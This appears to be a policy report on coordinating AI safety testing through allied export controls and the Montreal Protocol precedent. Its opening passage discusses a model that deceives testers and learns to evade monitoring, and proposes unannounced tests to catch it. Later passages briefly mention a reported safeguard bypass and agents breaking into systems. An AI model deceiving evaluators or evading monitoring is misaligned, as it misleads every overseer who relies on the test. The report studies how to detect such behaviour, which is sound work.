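Mutual recognition makes deception by a model more harmful, because a model that deceives one tester also misleads every country that accepts the result. Three countries using different methods might have caught it. To detect deception, testers can compare a model's behaviour in the test with records of its ordinary work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. METR says that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release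 evaluation does not provide. A developer might well give that access to its own government but refuse it to a foreign one.

Members could therefore keep the right to run an occasional test without warning, using methods they had not shared. The 1998 drug annex gives the importing country a narrower right to inspect a factory itself if a report raises serious concerns that the other side cannot resolve. Unannounced tests would bring back some of the delay that recognition is supposed to remove, so members might take turns, with at most one extra test per training run.

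## Aligning allied export controls

Allied governments have coordinated export controls for far longer than they have tested AI models. An export control is a law that requires a company to get a licence before selling certain goods to certain buyers. These laws already affect who can buy the chips for a frontier training run, so they are an obvious candidate for imposing a training requirement too. But their record is mixed, and allies spent much of 2026 arguing about them.

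### Why one country's ban fails

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese chip factories want 100 machines a year for laying thin films on silicon, and buy 40 from American companies, 40 from Japanese ones and 20 from Dutch ones. If the United States bans its companies from selling, and the Japanese and Dutch makers can build 30 more machines a year, the factories still get 90. American companies lose 40 sales, China loses only 10 machines, and the Japanese and Dutch makers can spend the income from 30 extra sales on research. If all three countries impose the ban, the factories get no machines until Chinese companies learn to build them.

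A ban on American companies would not stop sales of products that only foreign companies sell. Only ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan sell advanced immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon through a thin layer of water. The United States can stop those sales only by persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict them or by claiming authority over the companies. It claims this authority through foreign direct product rules, which extend American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools.

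### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in Paris in 1950 without a treaty and grew to 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members kept common lists of goods to withhold from communist countries. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item.

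Each government enforced the lists at home, and some did it badly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The machines were on the lists, but the companies misdescribed them in their licence papers. The case became public only in 1987. A common training requirement would have the same weakness if each member accepted its own developers' paperwork without checking it.

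CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, so any member can block a new control. Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale, whereas under CoCom one country could block another's export.

Russia can therefore keep a new chipmaking tool off the list. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have increasingly written matching controls into their national laws instead. In September 2024 the United States began waiving licence requirements for some exports, including certain quantum computers and chip tools, to countries that had adopted equivalent controls on them.

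Drafters of a training requirement should let a majority of members renew the technical annex proposed in the third section, which would otherwise lapse. Under the consensus rule, one reluctant government could end the tests for everybody by refusing to renew the annex.

### Chip tools, step by step

The American steps in the table come from *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

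| Date | Government | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for advanced AI chips and some chipmaking tools going to China; limits on Americans who help make advanced chips there |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines |
| October 2023 | United States | More tools covered, revised chip limits, more destinations |
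| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of two older ASML immersion machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools |

American toolmakers had to comply with the first American rule in October 2022, but their Japanese competitors had over nine more months and ASML had nearly eleven. The rule's new foreign direct product rules applied abroad, but they covered chips and supercomputers rather than tools. Washington instead negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands over tools. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it, and neither the Japanese nor the Dutch measure named China.

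Persuasion had worked before. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article against a bill discussed below, recounts how the first Trump administration stopped the sale to China of one of ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

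The December 2024 rule combined persuasion with a threat. It extended American authority to many foreign-made tools, but it exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, that had comparable controls or close ties to Washington. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt. This is a form of the equivalence described in the first section, since the Dutch and Japanese could write their own rules. But only the United States decided whose rules were good enough, and it could end a country's exemption.

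The rules still differ on servicing chipmaking machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines already installed in Chinese factories, even machines they could no longer sell there. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials may not do this at factories that make advanced chips. Servicing matters because the machines need spare parts and skilled engineers to keep working.

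### Sales and diversion while the rules differed

ASML's annual reports show China's share of the company's sales rising from about 14 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024. ASML was filling earlier orders, and Chinese factories were buying machines that were still legal, partly because they expected tighter rules, so the increase does not measure evasion. It shows how much equipment buyers can obtain when governments announce controls in stages.

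Some of those machines now make advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, widely uses immersion machines from ASML and Nikon on its 7-nanometre production lines, and that China has no domestic equivalent for volume production. American lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies buy equipment for older factories and later move it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

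Evidence that tools have been diverted outright is thinner. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one of its extreme ultraviolet machines might have ended up in China. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that ASML denied ever shipping one there. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says European controls have no leakage, though he was arguing against an American bill at the time.

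Chips are easier to access from abroad than tools, because a developer can rent them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, and attributed a lot of it to ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and other Chinese companies. He estimated that Meta had that much capacity worldwide at the start of 2024.

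The United States also opened a gap on its own. Since November 2023 it had required licenses for sales of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even those outside China. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) explains that a January 2025 rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. Four months later, the government stopped enforcing that rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* took the older requirement to be still in force, but others saw a loophole. BIS did not close it until May 31, 2026, and data centers could keep the chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips had been shipped by then.

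### The AI diffusion rule

The rule that caused this confusion was the most ambitious attempt so far to sort countries by their access to AI chips. The Biden administration published it on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. It divided the world into three tiers.

The first tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, Canada, Taiwan and ten EU members, which could receive advanced chips without individual licences. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes were to get almost none. Every other country had a limit on the total computing power it could import. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in this group. Germany and Poland, both members of the EU's single market, therefore had different access to the same chips.

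Small orders were exempt. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts the limit at 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed, per customer per year. That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Companies could get more controlled chips by becoming validated end users, which required them to report to BIS and meet security standards. A company from the United States or a partner country could get one authorization to build data centers almost anywhere if it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in those countries. A company from a middle-tier country could get an authorization for a particular country that covered over six times that country's entire ordinary allowance, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*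 (2025) dates the baseline security obligations to January 2026.

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This control applied only to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, and only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would "help build a trusted technological ecosystem around the world". Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration agreed with Nvidia. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would not enforce it, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The security conditions never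 took effect, so they provide no evidence of whether companies would have met them in return for chips.

### Whether any control has depended on how developers train

None of the controls described in this section makes a sale depend on how carefully a developer oversees training. The diffusion rule came closest, because it used training compute as a trigger and attached conditions to data centers. Those conditions were meant to stop theft and diversion, so a developer could have met all of them without testing an unfinished model for dangerous abilities.

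Other controls depend on who the customer is. A BIS policy statement of May 2025 treats training a model for a company based in China as a warning sign that the model might serve military intelligence or weapons programmes. The same training run for a Japanese customer would not raise that concern, even if the developer supervised it badly.

One rule does use outside testing. In January 2026 the United States set conditions for selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory tests the chips rather than any model, but the rule shows that a licence can depend on a third party's test. A government could in principle make a licence depend on a test of the model in training.

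### The June directive

In June 2026 the United States applied a control to the models themselves. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The department had warned that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* says the concern followed a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, causing the 18-day shutdown mentioned in the third section.

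The order came the week before the G7 summit in Evian. The Straits Times reports that it prompted the leaders' talks on the "trusted partners" scheme mentioned in the fifth section. Partners, which could be countries or companies, would use advanced American models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Losing Mythos mattered to them because it was built to find flaws in software. The leaders did not settle who could be a partner or what a partner would have to do to qualify. They discussed access to the models, though the summit might have been a natural place to ask for common oversight of training.

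The directive showed allies how much they depended on the United States. A British hospital or a French bank could lose an AI tool overnight because of a decision in Washington about a fault it had nothing to do with, and its own government could not appeal that decision. In September, the White House asked for models to be withheld from British testers, which showed that even a close ally still had no secure access.

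The episode also weakens the allies' main leverage over American developers, which is access to allied markets. In June allies had to do without a leading model, and a government whose banks rely on an American model for security will hesitate to ban it for breaching the training rules. The European Commission has proposed laws to build up European computing, chips and AI, but The Straits Times reports that critics think Europe is years behind.

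### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The main American-led group on AI supply chains is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centers. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August 2026 the group had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank.

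Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the usual criticisms of Pax Silica, that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada. Canada's absence is awkward for a training standard because Canada signed both the September call and the Paris Call.

At the group's summit on June 25, while Anthropic's models were probably still offline, 35 signatories issued a separate statement on AI that commits them to promoting "innovation-friendly regulation" (translated from ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece*, 2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the pledge as putting pro-growth policies ahead of strict AI regulation. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily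 through the lens of restriction". An earlier agreement between India and the United States goes further and refers to moving beyond "the paralysis of fear", according to Business Standard's *US Under Secy of State Helberg hails India-US pro-innovation AI approach*.

On November 15, 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) has the full text. The signatories agree on what they need to protect, under two headings. One is sensitive technologies, which include software and knowledge as well as goods. The other is critical infrastructure such as ports, energy and communications. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

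- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the supply chain
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign the following week, according to Anews, citing the Financial Times. It is unclear whether they did.

A training standard might fit under the last working group. The declaration's definition of sensitive technologies mostly concerns theft, illicit transfer and hostile buyers, but it also mentions "misuse" that could threaten the participants' security. A British official could argue that this covers a developer whose badly supervised agents break into other companies' systems. That reading would be strained, since the rest of the text is about keeping technology away from outsiders. A proposal for mandatory pauses in training would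 also be hard to reconcile with the first working group's purpose.

### The new rule on data centers

The day after the signing, BIS released the rule against rented computing power mentioned in the second section. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows the data center will give a company based in China or another restricted country remote access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this is about 750 H100 chips.

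That limit is low compared with the thresholds in AI law. At an assumed rate of roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 750 chips would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule can therefore make data centers identify customers well before a run is large enough to count as frontier training.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must keep records of how a data center checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data center will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that before shipping. The limit counts linked data centers together, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting its work between sites. A data center that later starts serving a restricted customer needs permission for chips it already has. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases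 New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule applies not only to the direct customer but also to anyone for whom that customer trains models.

Membership of Pax Silica brought little protection. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, though American companies there are exempt if they report each month. Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration the day before. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also adds a licence requirement for the UAE and will immediately disrupt some Israeli chip designers. Singapore, the UAE and Israel, three of the nine countries that had just signed with the United States, therefore faced new restrictions.

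### The MATCH Act

Congress may press the allies harder. Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would ban sales of immersion lithography machines to China and restrict sales and servicing to five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. As introduced, the bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its own to their companies.

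The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8, and by December senators were trying to attach a version to the annual defence bill. Amuse on X reports that the Senate version allows one extension of up to 90 days, and that the House version bars officials from using a waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice. Current law directs the president to seek allied controls consistent with American ones only "to the extent possible".

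The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of the Dutch company ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). On November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. It also reports that the Dutch had discussed a common European response in case the bill passes.

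The bill's supporters have a fair point that American companies face a restriction on servicing that their rivals do not. But their method could do more harm than good. If the Dutch come to expect any shared standard to lead to an American deadline, they will be more careful about signing the next one, including one on training.

### Whether this machinery could carry a training standard

There is a decent case that it could. BIS has legal powers, staff and records, which no international body for AI safety has. Suppliers already have to ask who is using a data center and for whom. Suppose a licence to ship chips to a data center in Canada required the operator to refuse any run above 10²⁶ FLOP until the developer had filed a safety case with the Canadian regulator. The operator would have a strong reason to comply, since it would want more chips next year. The December 2024 exemption suggests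 how allies might join in, with each writing its own version of the condition. (Denying chips to countries that refuse the standard is a separate matter, for the tenth section.)

The objections are stronger, and the most important one is geographic. Most frontier developers do much of their training in the United States, on chips that never need an export licence. A condition on exported chips would bind a data center in Canada or Japan but not one in Texas, which would give developers a new reason to train in Texas. Only an American domestic law could fix that, and if Congress passed one, the export condition would supplement it.

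The purpose of the controls is also a problem. American export law directs the government to protect national security and foreign policy, and the chip rules exist to hold back China. A training standard would be worth more if China adopted it too, but it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a safety standard that came with licence terms designed to contain China. VOA (2026) paraphrases China's foreign ministry as opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in its response to the San Francisco Declaration.

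Commercial bargaining is a further problem. In 2025 Trump agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended export controls to the affiliates of listed Chinese companies. Amuse on X praises this as evidence that a negotiable rule can win concessions. That may be true for a trade negotiator, but a safety test is weak if a government can suspend it in exchange for a trade concession, and developers would have little reason to invest in meeting it.

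The crowding-out objection mostly holds, at least for Pax Silica, whose members have already promised regulation that favours growth. It is weaker against using export-control records. Regulators would need to know who is training what, and the November rule makes companies collect some of that information about customers tied to restricted countries. Allies could pass their own laws requiring data centers to run the same customer checks and report every large training run to a safety regulator, which would decide how the developer must train.

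## What the Montreal Protocol's trade measures did

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, used trade bans to bring countries in, unlike the export controls described above, which are meant to keep goods away from a rival. Any country could escape the bans by joining. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, and is the usual precedent for enforcing an agreement through trade. The bans very probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because rich countries also offered money and extra time, and chemical companies were developing substitutes.

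### The ozone problem and the 1987 treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they survive in the lower atmosphere and drift upward. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. With less ozone, more radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. A ton of CFCs does the same harm wherever it is released, so a country can benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own.

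CFCs were also useful because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) cites an estimate that American companies used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, and that over $128 billion of installed equipment in the United States relied on them.

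The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed that developed countries would halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. They would also freeze both for three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1993.

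### Article 4, paragraph by paragraph

The trade measures are in Article 4. The table shows the 1987 wording, from the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *Article 4*, alongside later events. "Controlled substances" are the chemicals that the treaty limits.

| Paragraph | 1987 text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parties ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's start | Applied from January 1, 1990 |
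| 2 | Developing-country parties may not export them to non-parties from January 1, 1993 | Extended to all parties |
| 3 | Parties list products that contain the substances, then ban imports of them from non-parties | List took effect in May 1992; bans due within a year |
| 4 | Parties decide within five years whether they can restrict products made with the substances but not containing them | Parties decided in 1993 that they could not |
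| 5 | Parties discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the substances | Kept, with new wording |
| 6 | Parties give no new subsidies, aid, credits or insurance for exports that would help non-parties make them | Kept |
| 7 | Equipment for recycling, destruction or substitutes is exempt from paragraphs 5 and 6 | Kept |
| 8 | Parties may import from a non-party that they find in full compliance and that has submitted data | Extended to exports |

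Paragraph 2 did not originally bind developed countries, but another part of the treaty gave them a reason to prefer customers that had joined. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 tons of CFCs and exported 30 to a non-party, its consumption counted as 70 tons before 1993 and 100 afterwards. With a limit of 80 tons, it would have had to make 20 tons less or persuade its customer to join.

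The list under paragraph 3 had six categories: vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation panels and pipe covers, and the ingredients of some plastic foams. The OECD's summary dates the import ban to May 1992, but the treaty gave parties a year after the list took effect to impose it. Parties never drew up lists for the substances they added later. They expected to phase out those chemicals before a ban could start, and the main producers had joined the treaty by then.

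Paragraph 4 could have affected far more trade, because companies used CFCs to make products from electronics to flash-frozen food. In 1993 the treaty's panel of technical and economic experts studied whether customs officers could enforce a ban on products made with CFCs. Laboratories could find traces of the chemicals in some products, at great expense, but no traces remained where a factory had used CFCs only to clean circuit boards. The panel advised against a ban, and the parties agreed at their meeting in Bangkok that year.

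Under paragraph 8, a country that refused to join could keep trading with members if it cut its CFCs as much as they did and reported its figures. That made it harder for outsiders to complain that the ban was only a way to shut out competitors.

The amended text that UNEP publishes also treats a country as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. By the autumn of 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990, which added carbon tetrachloride, a solvent also used to make CFCs, and other chemicals. The other 47 countries therefore counted as non-parties for carbon tetrachloride, even though they were parties for the main CFCs.

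### The rest of the bargain

The treaty could take effect on January 1, 1989, only if at least eleven countries or blocs, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption, had ratified it. This was a minimum-participation clause of the kind discussed in the fourth section. The United States accounted for about a third of the world's use, so the treaty could hardly have started without it. The European Community used nearly as much and had almost the same power to block it.

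Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year got ten more years to meet each limit. Developed countries could exceed their own production limits by up to 15 percent to supply these countries, which gave poorer countries less reason to build CFC factories. But the delay also split the world market, and by 1997 African governments were complaining that they had become a market for used refrigerators that still needed CFCs.

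Time alone did not bring many developing countries into the Protocol. At their London meeting in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra money they spend to comply. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to be added when India and China joined. The next two three-year budgets were $510 million and $540 million, and Barrett puts total contributions at $2.27 billion by July 2007. In 1997, the World Bank planned to spend $250 million of the Fund's money to eliminate the use of at least 50,000 tons of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. That is at most $5,000 a ton.

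A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs the Fund, and if it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each group. At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme that the UN agencies and the World Bank had submitted because it found them confusing and overlapping (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*).

The treaty was also unusually easy to tighten. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But two-thirds of the parties can speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Since 1990 the two-thirds has had to include majorities of both developed and developing countries. The parties used this procedure to turn the 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out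 by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses. A country that joined in 1989 was therefore agreeing to limits that had not yet been set, though in practice the parties decided by consensus.

### The argument that the bans made the treaty enforce itself

Barrett considers the trade restriction the main reason that countries joined and complied. As more countries joined, a country outside the treaty had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell refrigerators. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point like the one in the fourth section's example. Barrett also credits the limits on consumption. A party that closed its CFC factories could not simply import what it had stopped making, so companies had less reason to move production abroad. The OECD found very few documented cases of factories relocating to escape the treaty.

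The ban on importing CFCs from non-parties applied from January 1990, when much of the world was still outside the protocol, and members had to enforce it. Barrett says that members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. This is true only in the loose sense that they never waged a long campaign against a large country that stayed out. In 1997 only 24 countries remained outside, with about 120 million people between them, and none was a significant producer or consumer of CFCs.

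South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the best-documented case of a country that joined to protect its trade. Its production of ozone-depleting substances rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could probably have become self-sufficient in them. Early estimates of its compliance costs were also much higher than anything it expected to receive from the Fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, over fifty times the Fund's first three-year budget, and sold heavily to the United States and Europe.

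A circuit board cleaned with CFCs usually contains none, so much of that trade would have been at risk only under paragraph 4. The parties gave up on paragraph 4 as impracticable the year after South Korea joined. Nobody yet knew in 1992 that it was impracticable, so the threat may still have helped to bring in an important producer. The OECD also lists several other reasons that South Korea had for joining, including the grace period, technical help and signals from multinational companies that CFCs would be phased out.

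Barrett has since extended the argument to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in many uses. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, which he co-wrote, credits the amendment's trade ban with making ratification in every country's interest and cites bipartisan support in the US Senate. But the Senate voted in 2022, and the ban does not start until 2033. Senators may have worried about a penalty that far off, but American companies that made the replacements for HFCs also wanted the amendment.

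### Producers, substitutes, science and money

Most rival explanations begin with the companies. American producers faced stricter rules at home whatever happened abroad, and DeSombre argues that they preferred an international agreement to a national law that left foreign competitors unregulated. During the negotiations, their trade association and DuPont, the largest American producer, called for international regulation. In October 1986 DuPont had announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives. A substitute that costs more than CFCs sells badly while CFCs are legal, so the treaty created the market DuPont needed.

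DuPont overestimated that market. In 1989 it expected two families of related chemicals, HCFCs and HFCs, to replace 39 percent of CFC use by 2000. Four years later it lowered its estimate to 26 percent, because so many customers had found that they could do without such chemicals. Texas Instruments redesigned its production to need less cleaning and saved over $300,000 a year. DuPont's mistake does not weaken the explanation, since the company based its choice on what it expected to earn.

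Such savings make the treaty look easier now than it did in 1987, when industries said they had no economically viable alternatives. The treaty then gave chemists and engineers a reason to look for some. Cheap substitutes therefore help to explain why parties could bring the deadlines forward, but they cannot fully explain why governments signed the treaty, because they were partly a result of it.

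Scientific certainty explains even less about the 1987 agreement. DeSombre calls the Protocol the first global environmental treaty about a problem that was still only theoretical, because nobody had yet observed CFCs destroying the ozone layer. This is slightly overstated, since scientists had already reported the ozone hole, though they had not yet settled what caused it. Expeditions in the late 1980s then found more damage than the models had predicted, which is a good explanation for the tighter limits of 1990 and 1992.

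American leadership mattered at the beginning. The United States had already restricted aerosols and pressed for international controls, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. But American pressure does not explain why India and China said they would join only if they got adequate financial help. India had been planning to expand its CFC industry. Both countries joined after they got the help.

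*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis, argues that developing countries could have demanded more than they did, since their future CFC use could have undone everybody else's cuts. It also considers the ten-year grace period a source of instability. DeSombre similarly worried in 2000 that large developing countries might take the money and the extra years and then refuse to stop. On the whole they did stop, with one serious exception described below.

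### Evidence that can tell these explanations apart

It is easier to separate the reasons the treaty began from the reasons it spread. The trade ban could reassure the first members that they would not lose business to nonmembers, but it could not punish the United States or the European Community for staying out of a treaty that did not yet exist. Domestic law and the companies' interests better explain why those founders joined, and the founders made most of the early cuts. The OECD reprints the following consumption figures, in tons weighted by how much each chemical damages the ozone layer.

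| Country or region | 1986 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | About zero | −100% |
| European Community/Union | 343,000 | 39,700 | −88% |
| Japan | 135,000 | 19,700 | −85% |
| Russia | 129,000 | 32,600 (1993) | −75% |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 | +95% |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 | +15% |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 | +193% |

China, South Korea and India were all members by 1994 but were still using more ozone-depleting substances than in 1986, as the grace period allowed. Anything the trade bans had achieved there by then was therefore a promise to cut later. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts of the late 1980s looked like what countries would have chosen without a treaty. That is plausible for a 50 percent cut, but much less plausible for a complete phase-out that included India and China.

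The trade bans were in the text from 1987, and the first took effect in January 1990. But according to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined until after the London meeting that created the Fund, so the bans alone were not enough. The OECD concludes that the Fund brought in India and China, and that once they had joined, the trade restrictions made joining worthwhile for practically every other country. The dates would also fit if small countries had joined mainly for the grants, and the OECD says that it cannot separate the causes.

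Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, uses the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol to estimate whether governments sped up or slowed down one another's ratification, and by how much. A trade ban should make one government's ratification lead others to join sooner, while free-riding should lead them to wait. Wagner models the treaty as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, while the net benefit of membership grows over time, then changes parts of the model to explore which mechanisms could have produced the estimated effect.

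Ratification dates can mislead as evidence that countries influenced one another. If substitutes became cheaper everywhere in 1991, or a grant programme opened that year, many countries would ratify soon afterwards without having influenced one another. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) found no influence of other countries' decisions on ratification of the Protocol. That counts against a strong tipping effect, though a government may still have joined because of what it expected others to do.

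Comparisons across many agreements provide only limited evidence of what the trade measures did. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examined 647 environmental agreements and found that those with provisions restricting economic activity tend to have more amendments. The Montreal Protocol fits this pattern. But governments that care strongly about a problem may be more willing both to restrict trade and to keep amending the treaty, so the restrictions may not be what leads to more amendments.

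The most useful comparison would be among countries with the same access to the Fund. If the trade bans led countries to join, those that exported refrigerators, cars and electronics to members should have joined earlier than those that made such goods only for domestic sale. If money led them to join, countries that expected larger grants should have joined earlier. If substitutes did, exporters and non-exporters should have joined at about the same time. South Korea fits the first pattern and India the second, but a single country is weak evidence for either explanation.

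### Smuggling in the 1990s

Article 4 restricted trade with countries outside the Protocol, but the worst failures occurred among members. Developed countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996, but their people still owned air conditioners and refrigerators that needed them. Factories in developing countries could still make CFCs legally, as could some factories elsewhere that supplied those countries. Trade in recycled CFCs was also legal. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, or declared that a cargo was only passing through a country and then sold it there. The OECD repeats a remark that for a time only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami, and cites an estimate that 20,000 tons of CFCs were smuggled a year, about as much as Japan's reported consumption in 1994.

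DeSombre attributes part of the black market to how governments carried out the treaty at home. The United States, for example, taxed CFCs heavily, which encouraged companies to switch to substitutes but also made smuggling CFCs more profitable.

Members that broke the rules got gentler treatment than outsiders. Russia was still producing CFCs after the 1996 deadline. After a committee of ten governments reviewed the case, the parties recommended that international donors help pay for Russia's phase-out. The treaty's procedure also allowed the parties to issue a caution and perhaps suspend a member's rights, but its drafters had feared that a country on trial would become defensive and stop cooperating. Russia did restrict its own exports from July 1996. An outsider that behaved the same way would have lost its legal trade in CFCs with every member.

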